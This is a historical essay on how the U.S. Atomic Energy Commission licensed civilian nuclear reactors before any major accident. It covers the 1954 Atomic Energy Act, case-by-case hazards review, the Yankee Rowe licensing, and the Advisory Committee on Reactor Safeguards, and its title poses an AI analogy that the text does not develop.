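# How the United States Licensed Nuclear Reactors Before Any Major Accident, and Whether AI Resembles the Case

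## How reactors passed from military monopoly to licensed private industry

The U.S. Congress opened nuclear power to private business with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. Until then the federal government had held a near-total monopoly on reactors. Under the new law, a company could own a reactor if the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave it a permit to build and later a license to operate. The AEC was a civilian agency led by five commissioners. From 1947 to early 1975, it built the country's nuclear weapons and both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

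Governments often write safety laws after a disaster, but the 1954 Act became law before the United States had any nuclear power stations. President Dwight Eisenhower signed it on 30 August. A week later, he passed a "neutron wand" over a counter to start a bulldozer 1,200 miles away at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, where the country's first full-scale plant was to be built (Holl, Anders and Buck, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, 1986). *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, dates the first operating license for a privately owned reactor, an experimental one, to August 1957.

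So the licensing law came before the industry, and well before any major accident, here meaning one at a commercial plant that seriously harms the public. This raises the question of how anyone could judge the safety of plants that had no track record.

### What could go wrong in a reactor

A nuclear power station differs from a coal-fired one mainly in its source of heat. When a uranium 235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, or fission, into lighter atoms, releasing energy and two or more neutrons. These neutrons can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The fuel sits in bundles of thin metal tubes that make up the core. In most designs a moderator, such as water or graphite, slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. A coolant, often the same water, flows past the tubes and carries off the heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine. Operators stop the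 reaction by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons. One pound of uranium 235, fully split, yields about ten million kilowatt-hours of heat. Engineers rate a plant by its heat output (thermal megawatts) or its electrical output (electric megawatts), and early plants converted roughly a quarter of their heat into electricity.

The main danger comes from fission products, the lighter atoms left over from fission. Most are intensely radioactive, and they build up in the fuel as the reactor runs. They harm nobody outside the plant while they stay inside the metal tubes.

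They also make it impossible to switch a reactor off completely. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fission products keep decaying and heating the fuel. This leftover heat is six or seven percent of full power at the moment of shutdown and falls to around one percent within a few hours. In a plant of 240 thermal megawatts, about the size of Shippingport, that means some 15 megawatts at first. If the coolant has leaked away or stopped flowing, the heat builds up until the tubes fail and then the fuel melts, which is called a meltdown. Melting fuel releases much of its radioactive gas and vapor, and it may burn through the steel vessel that holds it. The last barrier is the containment, a sealed structure around the reactor. Safety experts worried about a cloud of fission products drifting over a town, not a bomb-like explosion, because the fuel of an ordinary water-cooled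 plant is too dilute for that.

### The monopoly of 1946

The United States first developed reactors to make plutonium for bombs, and the wartime Manhattan Project built three large ones for this purpose at Hanford, Washington. Congress treated the whole technology as part of weapons work in its first postwar law on the subject, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the sole owner of all fissionable material in the country and of the plants that produced it, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Universities and companies could borrow some material for research but could not own it.

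The secrecy rules were just as broad. Congress created a legal category called restricted data, which covered everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the AEC chose to release it. An engineer's notes on cooling a power reactor were therefore secret as soon as they were written. Anyone who passed on restricted data intending to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Contractors had to agree in writing not to let anyone see such data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the AEC had granted clearance.

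The 1946 Act already contained a licensing scheme. Once a civilian use of atomic energy became practical, the AEC had to report to the president on its likely social, political, economic and international effects. Congress would then have ninety days to consider the matter before the AEC could issue any license, and licensees had to be equipped to meet whatever safety standards the AEC set. Congress had thus adopted the idea of permission before use eight years before the 1954 Act, which is better known for it. The scheme had little practical effect on power reactors, however, because the 1946 Act also forbade licenses for almost any activity that produced fissionable material as a byproduct, and reactors running on natural or lightly enriched uranium produce plutonium.

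The monopoly loosened gradually. The AEC hired private firms to run its plants and laboratories, so companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse learned the technology. In 1950 Charles Thomas of the Monsanto Chemical Company offered to build reactors at the firm's expense and sell the electricity to customers and the plutonium to the government. The AEC responded in January 1951 by letting engineers with security clearances from interested companies study its reactor data. An experimental reactor in Idaho produced a little electricity that December, and the Navy's prototype submarine reactor generated power in 1953.

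Shippingport shows how much private involvement the old law allowed. The plant was to deliver 60 megawatts of electricity using a design that grew out of the submarine program. Because no company could legally own the reactor, the AEC owned it, while the Duquesne Light Company of Pittsburgh owned the turbine and bought steam from the AEC.

The urgency to build reactors came from the Cold War rather than from any immediate need for electricity. A presidential commission had warned in 1952 that fossil fuels might run short around the world, but not before 1975. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the urgency mainly to fear of losing prestige to Britain and, far worse, to the Soviet Union. In 1953, Commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and said energy-hungry countries would drift toward Moscow if the Soviets won. For these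 reasons, the people who wrote the licensing law wanted reactors built soon.

### What Congress changed in 1954

Eisenhower asked for a new law in February 1954. The AEC supplied two draft bills, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the committee of both houses that wrote atomic law and oversaw the AEC, preferred to draft its own. Its counsel, George Norris Jr., modeled the licensing provisions on the Communications Act of 1934, under which the government licensed radio stations. According to Mazuzan and Walker, he copied that act's provisions almost word for word. The two-step procedure for licensing reactors therefore owed more to his choice of precedent than to any theory of reactor accidents. A broadcaster needed one approval to build a station and another to go on the air. Likewise, a reactor owner would need a permit to build the plant and, once it was finished as the permit required,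 a license to load fuel and run it.

Private companies gained the right to own reactors and could get access to restricted data, still subject to clearances and criminal penalties. But the United States kept title to all plutonium, uranium 233 and enriched uranium, which the Act calls special nuclear material and which can be used in reactors or bombs. A utility would therefore have to borrow the fuel for its reactor. The AEC thought this impractical if companies were to own the reactors. The Joint Committee kept the rule because it believed Congress would never pass a bill letting private parties own enough material for weapons.

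The 1954 Act gave the AEC broad authority over safety. It refers repeatedly to the "health and safety of the public" and empowered the AEC to set standards for the "design, location, and operation" of reactors, but it does not explain what would make a reactor dangerous or how safe one had to be. Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of safety in the legislative record and hardly any attempt to define the hazards. The House and Senate reports leaned toward reassurance, stating that wider participation in nuclear power "need not bring with it attendant hazards". The Act is therefore not proof that legislators had foreseen a meltdown, since Congress left it to experts to identify the dangers.

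The Act also set up two kinds of reactor license, known by their section numbers. A class 103 license was for commercial plants, and the AEC could issue one only after finding in writing that the type of reactor had "practical value". The AEC and the Joint Committee took this to mean that the reactor type could compete on cost with other sources of energy, which none could yet do. Early power reactors therefore received class 104 licenses, which were meant for medical therapy, research and the demonstration of new designs. Legally, such a reactor counted as research and development even if a utility was selling its electricity to a large city.

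For class 104 reactors, Congress told the AEC to impose only the "minimum amount" of regulation that would let it meet its duties to national security and public safety. The AEC could also choose whether to charge class 104 licensees for using government fuel, whereas class 103 licensees had to pay.

Congress did not require a license for facilities that contractors built or ran for the AEC, so Shippingport, the first large plant, was outside the licensing system.

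### One agency to promote and to regulate

Congress told the AEC to encourage "widespread participation" in atomic energy and also to protect the public from it. Members of the Joint Committee had considered giving the two jobs to separate agencies, but they thought a conflict of interest within one agency would be a smaller problem than dividing the work. Mazuzan and Walker report two reasons. Two agencies would have competed for the few people in the country who understood reactors. The technology was also so young that separate agencies for developing and regulating it might have worked at cross-purposes and delayed the industry.

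The shortage of experts was real, though it may not explain everything. The AEC put licensing in a new Division of Civilian Application under Harold Price, one of its lawyers, and by the end of 1955 the division had 143 people. The group that assessed reactor hazards had joined it that autumn with one reactor engineer, one reactor physicist and two secretaries. The group grew to fourteen professionals within a year, so the AEC could find qualified people once it looked. Another branch of the division worked out which regulations the industry needed and also helped companies that wanted to enter the business, so the AEC's double role extended to individual offices.

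Walker and Wellock, historians at the agency that later inherited the AEC's regulatory work, judge that combining this work with military and promotional duties failed. In their account, the AEC put those other duties first and gradually lost public trust on safety as a result. They wrote with decades of hindsight; in 1954 the arrangement troubled few people in Washington.

The phrase "minimum regulation" linked the two jobs. Eisenhower had asked Congress to let the AEC set "minimum safety and security regulations", in keeping with a preference for private enterprise. Under a strict reading of the Act's instruction, the AEC must do everything public safety requires, and no more. But someone had to decide how much that was, and with no commercial plant in operation there was little evidence to use. AEC officials tended to worry about regulating too much. Commissioner Willard Libby feared that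 nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Lewis Strauss, the chairman, told the Joint Committee that the rules should not interfere with how companies managed themselves.

A 1955 argument over bookkeeping shows what this meant in practice. Price's staff had drafted rules requiring companies that held special nuclear material to keep double-entry accounts, take physical inventories, report regularly to the AEC and follow detailed precautions against theft. The commissioners found the draft too exacting, and Price came back with a version that dropped all of these requirements. He told them a licensee could keep its records "on the back of an envelope", so long as the AEC could come and look. He argued that the material was worth more than gold, so companies would guard it out of self-interest. Strauss was not satisfied, because a foreign agent piecing together a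 bomb would not care what the material was worth. Strauss had the stronger argument, since a company's financial loss is a poor measure of the harm a stolen bomb core could do. The episode also shows that government ownership of the fuel did not by itself ensure close supervision of it.

### Paying companies to go first

When he signed the Act, Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President* (1954) that its provisions were meant "eventually to relieve the taxpayer" of the cost of commercial nuclear power. Utilities liked the idea of reactors but were reluctant to pay for them. A reactor would cost far more to build and run than a coal plant, short-term profits were unlikely, and the hazards gave executives another reason to wait. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, told the Joint Committee in 1954 that accidents were possible however careful everyone was.

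The AEC responded in January 1955 with the Power Demonstration Reactor Program. Congress had barred it from funding the construction or operation of licensed reactors except through research arrangements, so it offered indirect help. The AEC would lend the fuel and waive the charge for its use for seven years, so the company would pay only for the fuel the reactor consumed. It would do agreed research in its own laboratories for free. It would also pay for some of the company's research under contracts with a fixed ceiling, with the company covering any overruns, and share the results with the rest of the industry. The company had to fund construction and most of the running costs.

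Four proposals arrived by the April deadline, each for a different kind of reactor:

| Proposer | Type of reactor | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Power Group, led by Commonwealth Edison of Chicago | Boiling water | Left the program in August 1955 and built the plant at Dresden, Illinois, without AEC research aid |
| Yankee Atomic Electric Company | Pressurized water | Began operating at Rowe, Massachusetts, in 1960 |
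| Consumers Public Power District, Nebraska | Sodium-cooled, with graphite moderator | Could not carry the financial risk, so the AEC took ownership of the reactor |
| Power Reactor Development Company, led by Detroit Edison | Fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses | Contract signed in 1956, then a long legal and political dispute |

Consolidated Edison of New York, whose managers disliked government involvement, stayed out of the program and planned a reactor at Indian Point, about 24 miles north of the center of New York City.

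The variety was deliberate, since nobody yet knew which design would prove best, but it meant regulators would face a new kind of reactor with almost every application. In September 1955 the AEC announced a second round, for smaller plants, and offered to finance and own the reactors itself, much as it had at Shippingport. Holl and colleagues see a dilemma in this: more government help made the projects less like private enterprise, but less help gave the government less say in how the technology developed.

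By August 1955 five companies or groups had announced plans to build reactors, more than the AEC had expected, according to Walker and Wellock. Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, had estimated after the Act passed that the new regulations would take at least "six months of solid work". Consolidated Edison and Commonwealth Edison applied for construction permits in 1955, while Price's staff was still drafting the rules for judging applications.

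## What an applicant had to show, case by case

Harold Price's licensing staff published draft rules for reactors in April 1955, a month after discussing them with utilities, equipment makers, chemical companies and research organizations. The rules became Part 50 of the AEC's regulations and applied to construction permits and operating licenses.

Part 50 required a license for any facility that produced or used more than a hundred grams of special nuclear material a year. Price's staff chose that threshold because AEC experts thought a facility exceeding it might affect national security or public safety. Pumps, motors and control rod drives needed no license of their own, since they could not hurt anyone until they were part of a reactor.

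The rules were much vaguer about how safe a reactor had to be. Mazuzan and Walker write that an application had to give "reasonable assurance" that the company would comply with the regulations, and that the company had to be "technically and financially qualified" to build and operate the plant. The license also could not be "inimical to the common defense and health and safety of the public". Another part of the regulations covered radiation protection, but no rule specified an acceptable probability of a serious accident.

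The financial test was partly a safety test, because members of the Joint Committee feared that a company short of money might take shortcuts in construction. Experience counted heavily toward technical qualification. In January 1960, an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hearing officer found Atomics International qualified to build a reactor at Piqua, Ohio. The AEC's decision cited thirteen small research reactors that the firm had built and a 12-megawatt experimental reactor that had run since 1957 and was of the same type as Piqua's.

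Reactor operators needed licenses too. Strauss had argued in 1954 that the plant's managers should answer for their operators, but members of the Joint Committee overruled him. One of them, Senator John Bricker, pointed out that pulling the wrong lever could affect a whole community. Price's staff kept the requirement light. Operators had to pass a practical test and a medical examination, while the company judged whether they were reliable. In April 1955 the rule affected four people in the country, all at a university research reactor in North Carolina.

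### Why officials set no numerical standard

AEC officials told the Joint Committee that they had no "rules of thumb" for judging reactor hazards, because nearly every application raised new problems or old ones in a new setting. A limit on how much the cooling water could boil, for instance, would have been useless for a reactor cooled with sodium.

Basic data were also missing. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the AEC's panel of outside safety experts, listed some of the gaps in 1957. Engineers did not fully know how steel behaved under stress in a reactor, how radiation changed the materials around the core, or how water reacted with metals such as uranium and zirconium. They also did not know what it would take to clean up a large area after a major accident.

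A limit on the probability of an accident would have been hard to enforce, since nobody could yet count failures at commercial plants and compare them with the limit. Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, told the Joint Committee in 1957 that his staff could name many of the factors that mattered and offer general guides for some of them, but might have to change the guides for a particular reactor. Walker and Wellock quote McCullough telling the committee in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

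### The hazards summary report

Each applicant wrote a hazards summary report for the experts to judge. The AEC had required these reports for its own reactors since 1951, and Price's staff adapted the requirement for private companies.

The report began by describing the reactor, its site, its safety mechanisms and the plan for running it, including how the company would dispose of radioactive waste. The designers then had to list every feature they knew could be hazardous, with the experiments, calculations and assumptions behind their assessment of each. They had to explain how they had reduced the risks. They also had to assume that something failed anyway, and estimate how much radioactive material would escape and what damage it would do.

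Much of the rest concerned the site. A company had to work out where contaminated liquid would drain after a major accident, what earthquakes of different strengths might do to the plant, and how the weather might carry a release toward people and industry. It also had to describe how the surrounding population was distributed and list important factories, military installations and public services that an accident might reach.

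The company applying for the license also wrote the main account of what could go wrong. This made some sense, since the designers knew the reactor best, but it meant reviewers had to look for accidents the applicant had missed.

### From first meeting to permit

An application usually started with informal talks between the company and the AEC's staff, which Mazuzan and Walker describe as numerous and long. The staff insisted that safety was the applicant's responsibility. The applicant's engineers had to reduce the chance of a serious accident to an acceptably low level and provide a second line of defense to limit the harm if one happened. The two sides discussed the containment, the site and the likely growth of nearby towns. The staff identified unsolved technical problems and shared the latest research from AEC laboratories, so the company could address many objections before it formally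 applied.

Once the formal application arrived, officials checked that it was complete and sent it around the agency. Different divisions examined the company's finances, its technical competence, the fuel it would need, and whether AEC plants could reprocess that fuel afterward. Price's hazards group, by then called the Hazards Evaluation Branch, had the central job of reviewing the hazards summary report. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), McCullough's panel of part-time outside experts, did its own review.

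Price's division then wrote a paper with its recommendation. The paper and the ACRS's opinion went through the general manager and the AEC's lawyers to the five commissioners. If the commissioners agreed, Price issued the construction permit. Consolidated Edison applied in 1955 and got its permit for Indian Point in May 1956.

In August 1957, the AEC granted the first private operating license to General Electric for its experimental boiling-water reactor at the company's Vallecitos laboratory near Pleasanton, California. Construction had started only fourteen months earlier.

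### Building before all the answers were in

Few applicants could supply all the technical data at the start, because they were still developing their reactors. Price's staff therefore wrote a clause into Part 50 allowing "extended time for providing technical information". It let the AEC issue a conditional, or provisional, construction permit. To get one, the applicant had to provide enough information for "reasonable assurance" that it could build the plant at the site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public", and that it would supply the missing information later.

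A conditional permit allowed a company to build a reactor but not to operate it. The Supreme Court explained in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), a ruling on the disputed permit for the Fermi reactor near Detroit, that the AEC would license operation only if the final hazards summary report showed reasonable assurance that the finished design was safe.

In early 1956, Fields expected that all the power demonstration reactors would need conditional permits, as would many research and medical reactors for the next few years. Waiting until each design was complete would have delayed the plants whose construction and testing were meant to supply the missing knowledge. The permit also guaranteed a company a supply of fuel and gave it some confidence that an operating license would follow.

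That confidence was also the arrangement's weak point. In theory, a company had a strong incentive to solve its safety problems, because it could not run the plant until it did. But the AEC would face its hardest decisions after the company had spent most of the money, when a refusal would be most painful for both. Walker and Wellock report that AEC officials knew the policy was open to dispute but saw no other way to develop nuclear power quickly.

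### Yankee Rowe, 1956 to 1961

The Yankee Atomic Electric Company's plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, is an example of how the process worked when nobody contested it. The company applied in July 1956 to build a pressurized-water reactor, the same general type as the one at Shippingport. At full size it would produce 492 megawatts of heat and 134 megawatts of electricity, though the first core would produce only 392 megawatts of heat.

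*Nuclear Reactor Design* (1957), a section of the company's preliminary hazards report, described a Westinghouse design that was still "subject to change in detail". Much of its safety argument consisted of margins. For example, water would enter the core at 491°F and warm by an average of 34.4°F. Some channels between the fuel tubes would run hotter than others, so the engineers multiplied the average rise by 3.36 to find the worst case. After correcting for the way water absorbs heat at different temperatures, they expected water to leave the hottest channel at 599°F. Water at the plant's pressure boils at 636°F, which left a margin of 37°F. The engineers warned that uncertain instrument readings might reduce it.

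The designers did a similar calculation for burnout, the point at which steam blankets a fuel tube and the tube overheats. They expected burnout at 1.55 million British thermal units per square foot per hour. The hottest spot in the core would give off about 449,000, less than a third of that, and their own rule was to stay below half.

The ACRS gave its opinion in September 1957. In its letter to Strauss, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1957) picked out three new features that needed experiments:

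- The operators would dissolve a neutron absorber in the cooling water to help keep the reactor shut down when cold. The committee wanted proof that it would not form significant solid deposits in the reactor.
- The design deliberately allowed small steam bubbles to form on the hottest fuel tubes.
- A large amount of plutonium would build up in the fuel and might change how the reactor responded to heat. A stable reactor slows down as it warms up, and the committee wanted to know whether this one would keep doing so.

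The committee had not seen detailed plans for the experiments and could not be sure they were adequate, so it told the company what the most important ones had to establish. It was still convinced that a reactor of this general type could run at Rowe with an "acceptably low risk", meaning that a harmful accident was a remote possibility and that, in its judgment, the danger to the public would be low even if one happened. The members gave no figure for either. Earlier experience with pressurized water reassured them, as did the isolated site and the containment, a steel sphere 125 feet across according to the American Nuclear Society's *A Yankee Success Story in Pictures*. The AEC issued the permit on 4 November 1957, and heavy construction began the following April.

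The company then persuaded the committee to change one of the experiments. The ACRS had wanted it to put plutonium into specially made fuel and test the fuel in a partial core before settling the design. In July 1958 the company objected that the results would be hard to interpret, because a partial core could not reproduce the real reactor's temperatures and neutron energies. It proposed instead to take measurements in the finished plant at start-up, after 2,000 hours and at intervals after that. Calculations by Westinghouse and a second firm suggested that plutonium would have only a minor effect, even over the fuel's full 10,000-hour life. The committee agreed to the change that October in its letter to the AEC, *Yankee Atomic Electric Company* (1958), and the Hazards Evaluation Branch agreed too. The company had a good technical argument, but the change meant that the plant would start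 up before anyone had measured the effect.

The AEC received the final hazards summary report in September 1959. After reviewing it, the ACRS wrote in *Yankee Nuclear Power Station* (1960) that the company had solved the problems of boiling and the dissolved absorber, and that the reactor could operate "without undue risk". In the same letter, the ACRS accepted in principle a late plan to let the plant keep running with some leakage between its two water systems, though the company had supplied no design details.

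The operating license of July 1960 came in stages. Johnson (1960), the head of the AEC's licensing branch, explained to an official at another agency that it at first covered only loading the fuel, starting the chain reaction and testing at low power. A further decision that month limited power to 392 thermal megawatts for a trial period.

A hearing officer described the problems found during the trial in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Intermediate Decision and Authorizing Power Operations to 485 Megawatts Thermal*, issued in June 1961. While workers were loading the fuel, the neutron count rose faster than expected, and they stopped for several days until physicists traced the cause to the order of loading. Some instruments did not fit through the openings in the reactor vessel's lid. Vibration in the turbine shaft delayed the trial by two weeks. In one test, the operators showed that if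 the main pumps failed, water would still circulate and carry off the leftover heat. But they also found that continuing to feed cold water to the steam generators would strengthen the chain reaction, so the company agreed to install an automatic cutoff for the feed pump. Human error caused some emergency shutdowns.

The hearing officer concluded that the trial had revealed no hazard greater than those already analyzed. In a footnote to his decision, however, he quoted the company's admission that the temperature fell more sharply after one kind of shutdown than its accident analysis had predicted. The discrepancy did not make the plant dangerous, but it shows that a trial at reduced power was useful, because some of the calculations were wrong even for the best-understood type of reactor.

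The ACRS settled the plutonium question in May 1961, when its *Report on Yankee Atomic Electric Company, Rowe, Massachusetts* (1961) noted that the first 2,000 hours of operation had produced no detectable effect. This was only a fifth of the fuel's expected life, and the committee asked the company to keep monitoring the core. Westinghouse and the company also recalculated the margins from measured values and found that, even at 485 thermal megawatts, the hottest spot would stay below half the burnout level.

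Nobody asked to intervene at the public hearing in June 1961. The Atomic Energy Commission then allowed the plant to run at 485 thermal megawatts until November 1997, forty years after the construction permit. The license let the commission's licensing director approve changes that raised no significant new hazard, but any request for more power had to go back to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and a public hearing. The process had taken almost five years, and the company had amended its application 28 times.

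### Relying on a small group of experts

Yankee's history supports judging each case separately. A fixed rule requiring the partial-core test would have forced the company to run an experiment that its own engineers, the AEC's staff and the ACRS all came to consider inferior. The same broad rules could also cover both Piqua's organic coolant and Vallecitos's boiling water, while letting reviewers ask different questions about each.

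But the quality of the review depended on a few people and on the information they received. The AEC division that developed reactors also ran the agency's safety research, and Price's staff could ask for results but had no control over the program. They got other data from the applicants and manufacturers. The ACRS's members had other jobs, and their workload grew quickly. Their predecessors had met twenty times in the six years to 1953, while the ACRS held seven full meetings in roughly the year to April 1955. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, lists about sixty items of ACRS correspondence for 1960, three of them about Yankee.

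In the first years outsiders could not check these judgments. There was no numerical standard to compare a reactor against, so they would have had to rely mainly on the experts' reasoning, which the AEC kept private. Anyone could look up records of license applications in the public document room the AEC opened in Washington in 1956, but the agency treated the staff's safety analyses and the ACRS's reports as internal papers and met with applicants behind closed doors. Even the Joint Committee did not routinely see the recommendations. Members of the public could ask for a hearing, but they had so little information beforehand that in practice they could do so only after the AEC had issued a permit, and the request had to arrive within thirty days. By 1961 the AEC's practice had changed enough for the ACRS's report on Yankee to appear in the public record of the hearing.

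The two safety reviews were not always fully separate. From late summer 1956 to mid-1957, McCullough worked for Price as deputy director in charge of hazards evaluation while still chairing the ACRS, which worried some of the committee's members.

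## Independent expert review of each reactor

The committee that reviewed Yankee was older than the licensing law. In June 1947 the AEC formed a Reactor Safeguard Committee to advise its general manager on the hazards of the government's own reactors. The physicist Edward Teller chaired it for six years. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the commissioners welcomed the committee's frankness but limited the committee to technical questions, because they believed they could not delegate the decision of how to weigh safety against the rest of the AEC's program.

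People who wanted reactors built quickly considered the committee a nuisance. Teller recalled that friends called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention" and teased him about working in the AEC's "Brake Department". Some of its advice was sweeping. After the commissioners had spent more than two years trying to settle on a program of experimental reactors, the committee told them, according to Idaho National Laboratory, to build the proposed reactors at a remote site rather than at any existing laboratory.

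In 1950 the AEC added an Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems, with members from science and industry, chaired by C. Rogers McCullough of the Monsanto Chemical Company. It looked at a reactor's surroundings, including the nearby population, property values, water and earthquakes. The two committees' work increasingly overlapped, so the AEC merged them in July 1953 as the ACRS, with McCullough as chairman.

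### Trials on paper

Teller thought trial and error, the usual way for an industry to learn, was too dangerous for reactors, so the trials "had to be on paper". He wrote that a mistake in making a car might kill up to ten people, and a mistake in an airplane's safety devices might kill 150. But a mistake that released a reactor's fission products in the wrong place could endanger a whole city.

His committee first asked a reactor's designers to imagine the worst accident it could have and design safety equipment to prevent it. The members then went through the plans and tried to think of a worse accident. If they found a plausible one, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate. In most cases the discussion made the designers cautious enough for the committee to tell the AEC that the reactor would be sufficiently safe.

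Designers later put their side of this exchange in writing in the hazards summary report. If neither the report nor the AEC staff's comments contained anything unusual, the committee gave its opinion without a formal meeting. For a new type of reactor or a major problem, the committee called in the staff and the contractor to answer questions. When the AEC had to approve a reactor on a busy college campus, the first outside its own program, it used the same committee and procedure, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*.

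The first engineer to serve on the committee rejected the method. He told Teller that safeguards should rest on experience, and that nobody could establish them for machines so new. He resigned after the first meeting, citing other duties. His objection was serious because, although the procedure could expose an accident the designers had missed, it could not rule out a worse one that the members had not thought of. Still, the experience he wanted could come only from running reactors, and somebody had to decide how to build them.

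A later critic, Devanney, instead rejects Teller's premise, calling it the "Intolerable Harm Lie". The two disagree about how much radioactivity would escape in an accident and how many people it would reach. The committee had never observed a large release, so its members had to reason about both.

### How much theory could establish

Some of that reasoning was on firm ground. McCullough, Mills and Teller, in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper for a 1955 conference in Geneva, worked out how fast a reactor could run out of control. Most neutrons appear at the moment of fission, but a small fraction emerge up to 80 seconds later. These delayed neutrons normally keep changes in power slow. If operators pull the control rods out too far, however, the chain reaction can grow without waiting for them. The time in which power multiplies by *e*, or about 2.7, is then

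*T* = *t* / *k*

where *t* is the average time between one generation of neutrons and the next, and *k* is the fraction by which the reaction exceeds the level at which it can do without delayed neutrons. For a large reactor that uses slow neutrons, *t* is about a thousandth of a second. With *k* at 0.01, *T* is a tenth of a second. Seven such intervals multiply the power about a thousand times, so the whole surge takes 0.7 seconds.

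No operator could react in that time, so the reactor needed automatic shutdown. Because of the calculation, the three authors also wanted control rods that came out slowly but could go back in quickly from any position. They especially disliked safety rods that could not be reinserted until operators had withdrawn them completely and cocked them.

Even in the fastest type of reactor, they expected a runaway to throw parts about at only a few meters per second, as in a car crash. But it might still release the fission products by breaking the reactor open or starting a chemical reaction among its materials. A reactor of 250 thermal megawatts would make about 100 kilograms of fission products in a year. They calculated that this amount could contaminate a layer of air one kilometer deep and a thousand kilometers on each side up to the permitted limit. The calculation illustrates how toxic a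 reactor's contents were, but it doesn't predict the effects of an accident, because no real accident would spread them so evenly.

Theory was much less able to predict how often people would make the mistakes that started such accidents. The same paper called reactors "deceptively safe". A runaway required several serious errors, but over a long enough period someone would make them, and "any system can be defeated by a great enough fool". There had been too few accidents to estimate the risk statistically, as car insurers did. The paper said the industry had been "exceedingly lucky so far" that no runaway reactor had killed anyone and could not count on this luck to last, so operators should be as careful after ten years of safe running as on the first day.

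William Mitchell, the AEC's general counsel, instead told Congress that year that the agency's "extraordinary reactor safety record" owed much to the committee's strict criteria. The committee may well have prevented accidents, but a clean record over a few reactors and a few years could not show how much of it was due to skill. McCullough and Teller's caution is more persuasive than Mitchell's claim because they had more reason than anyone to take credit for the record.

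### A legal duty to review

Until 1957 the ACRS existed only because the AEC wanted it. The commissioners could also overrule it, and did so in 1956. They let a company start building the Fermi reactor although the committee didn't have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe. In 1957 Congress wrote the committee into law. Insurers were among its supporters, and a vice president of Liberty Mutual told the Joint Committee that the ACRS performed "an extremely useful function".

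The 1957 law allowed up to fifteen members, appointed for four-year terms, and the NRC's *ACRS Committee Membership List* for that year has ten names. It also required the ACRS to review every license application for a power reactor or large test reactor and to report on it publicly. The commissioners still made the final decision, but they could no longer skip the review.

The AEC interpreted the law as covering amendments to permits and licenses too, which soon became a burden. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026), a Columbia University study of the ACRS, describes two official inquiries into the problem in 1961. The Joint Committee's staff found that applicants had to satisfy the AEC's staff and then present the same material to the ACRS, sometimes for minor changes. The AEC's own study proposed that the ACRS's part-time experts review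 only significant or novel cases.

Frank Gifford, the committee's chairman, thought nobody yet knew enough to judge what even fairly small changes might do, and he wanted the committee to see all the substantial ones. But he told Congress in April 1962 that he did not want to check every change "down to the thread of every nut and bolt". William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric's atomic division, suggested letting the ACRS choose which applications to review. He argued that the committee would be a doubtful check on the AEC's staff if the staff made that choice.

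Congress did not take Kennedy's advice. Under the 1962 law, the ACRS still had to review every new application, but it would review an amendment only if the commissioners thought it advisable. One commissioner, Loren Olson, expected the AEC to keep sending all the changes to the committee so that it could sort them informally. That would have met Gifford's concern, but only for as long as the AEC chose to do it.

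### Reviews that changed a design

The experts' doubts changed the plant that Atomics International planned for Piqua, Ohio. Its reactor was to use an organic liquid, instead of water, to cool the core and slow the neutrons. In August 1958 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards heard a short presentation from the AEC's staff. The committee's *Proposed Nuclear Power Reactor for the City of Piqua, Ohio* (1958) gave the tentative view that the site was not suitable.

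Later that year the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards explained why. The site was in an urban area, with no empty zone around the reactor. Neither the weather nor the local water conditions would disperse radioactive material safely, and the organic liquid could catch fire. The members liked the reactor and knew an experimental version had run well, but this did not change their opinion of the site.

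The company submitted a revised plan in April 1959. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards still disliked putting power reactors next to populated areas, but said in May that it could accept this one if the company built the containment described in the new plan and reduced the maximum leakage. In July the committee agreed, with conditions, that construction could go ahead. Its *Report on Piqua Nuclear Power Facility, Piqua, Ohio* (1961) described the containment as adequate. In effect, the members had relied on judgment alone to accept a stronger building in place of greater distance from the public.

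Five years after the Piqua compromise, the committee's review of the Connecticut Yankee plant raised the possibility of an accident closer to the ones Teller had asked his members to imagine. In a pressurized-water reactor, the control rods pass through the wall of a vessel of high-pressure water. If a rod's housing broke, the pressure could shoot the rod out and cause a sudden surge in power. McCullough and colleagues had written in 1955 that, in fast-neutron reactors, only special pneumatic machinery could move rods quickly enough to cause an explosive accident, but at Connecticut Yankee the cooling water could supply the force. According to Bowen and colleagues, the review led to design changes in large water-cooled reactors generally.

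The committee also raised issues outside the reactor. In 1966 it reported that too little thought had gone into planning for emergencies, and regulators eventually set minimum requirements for emergency plans.

A more recent case shows that the method still works on new designs. NuScale Power applied in 2016 for approval of a small reactor, and by 2020 the committee had discussed the design at 40 meetings and written 27 reports. It concluded that the design was safe enough but listed several problems it wanted to look at again. One concerned boron, which is dissolved in the cooling water to absorb neutrons. If water with too little boron reached the core, the chain reaction could restart after shutdown. NuScale changed the design in its next application, and the committee then recommended approval.

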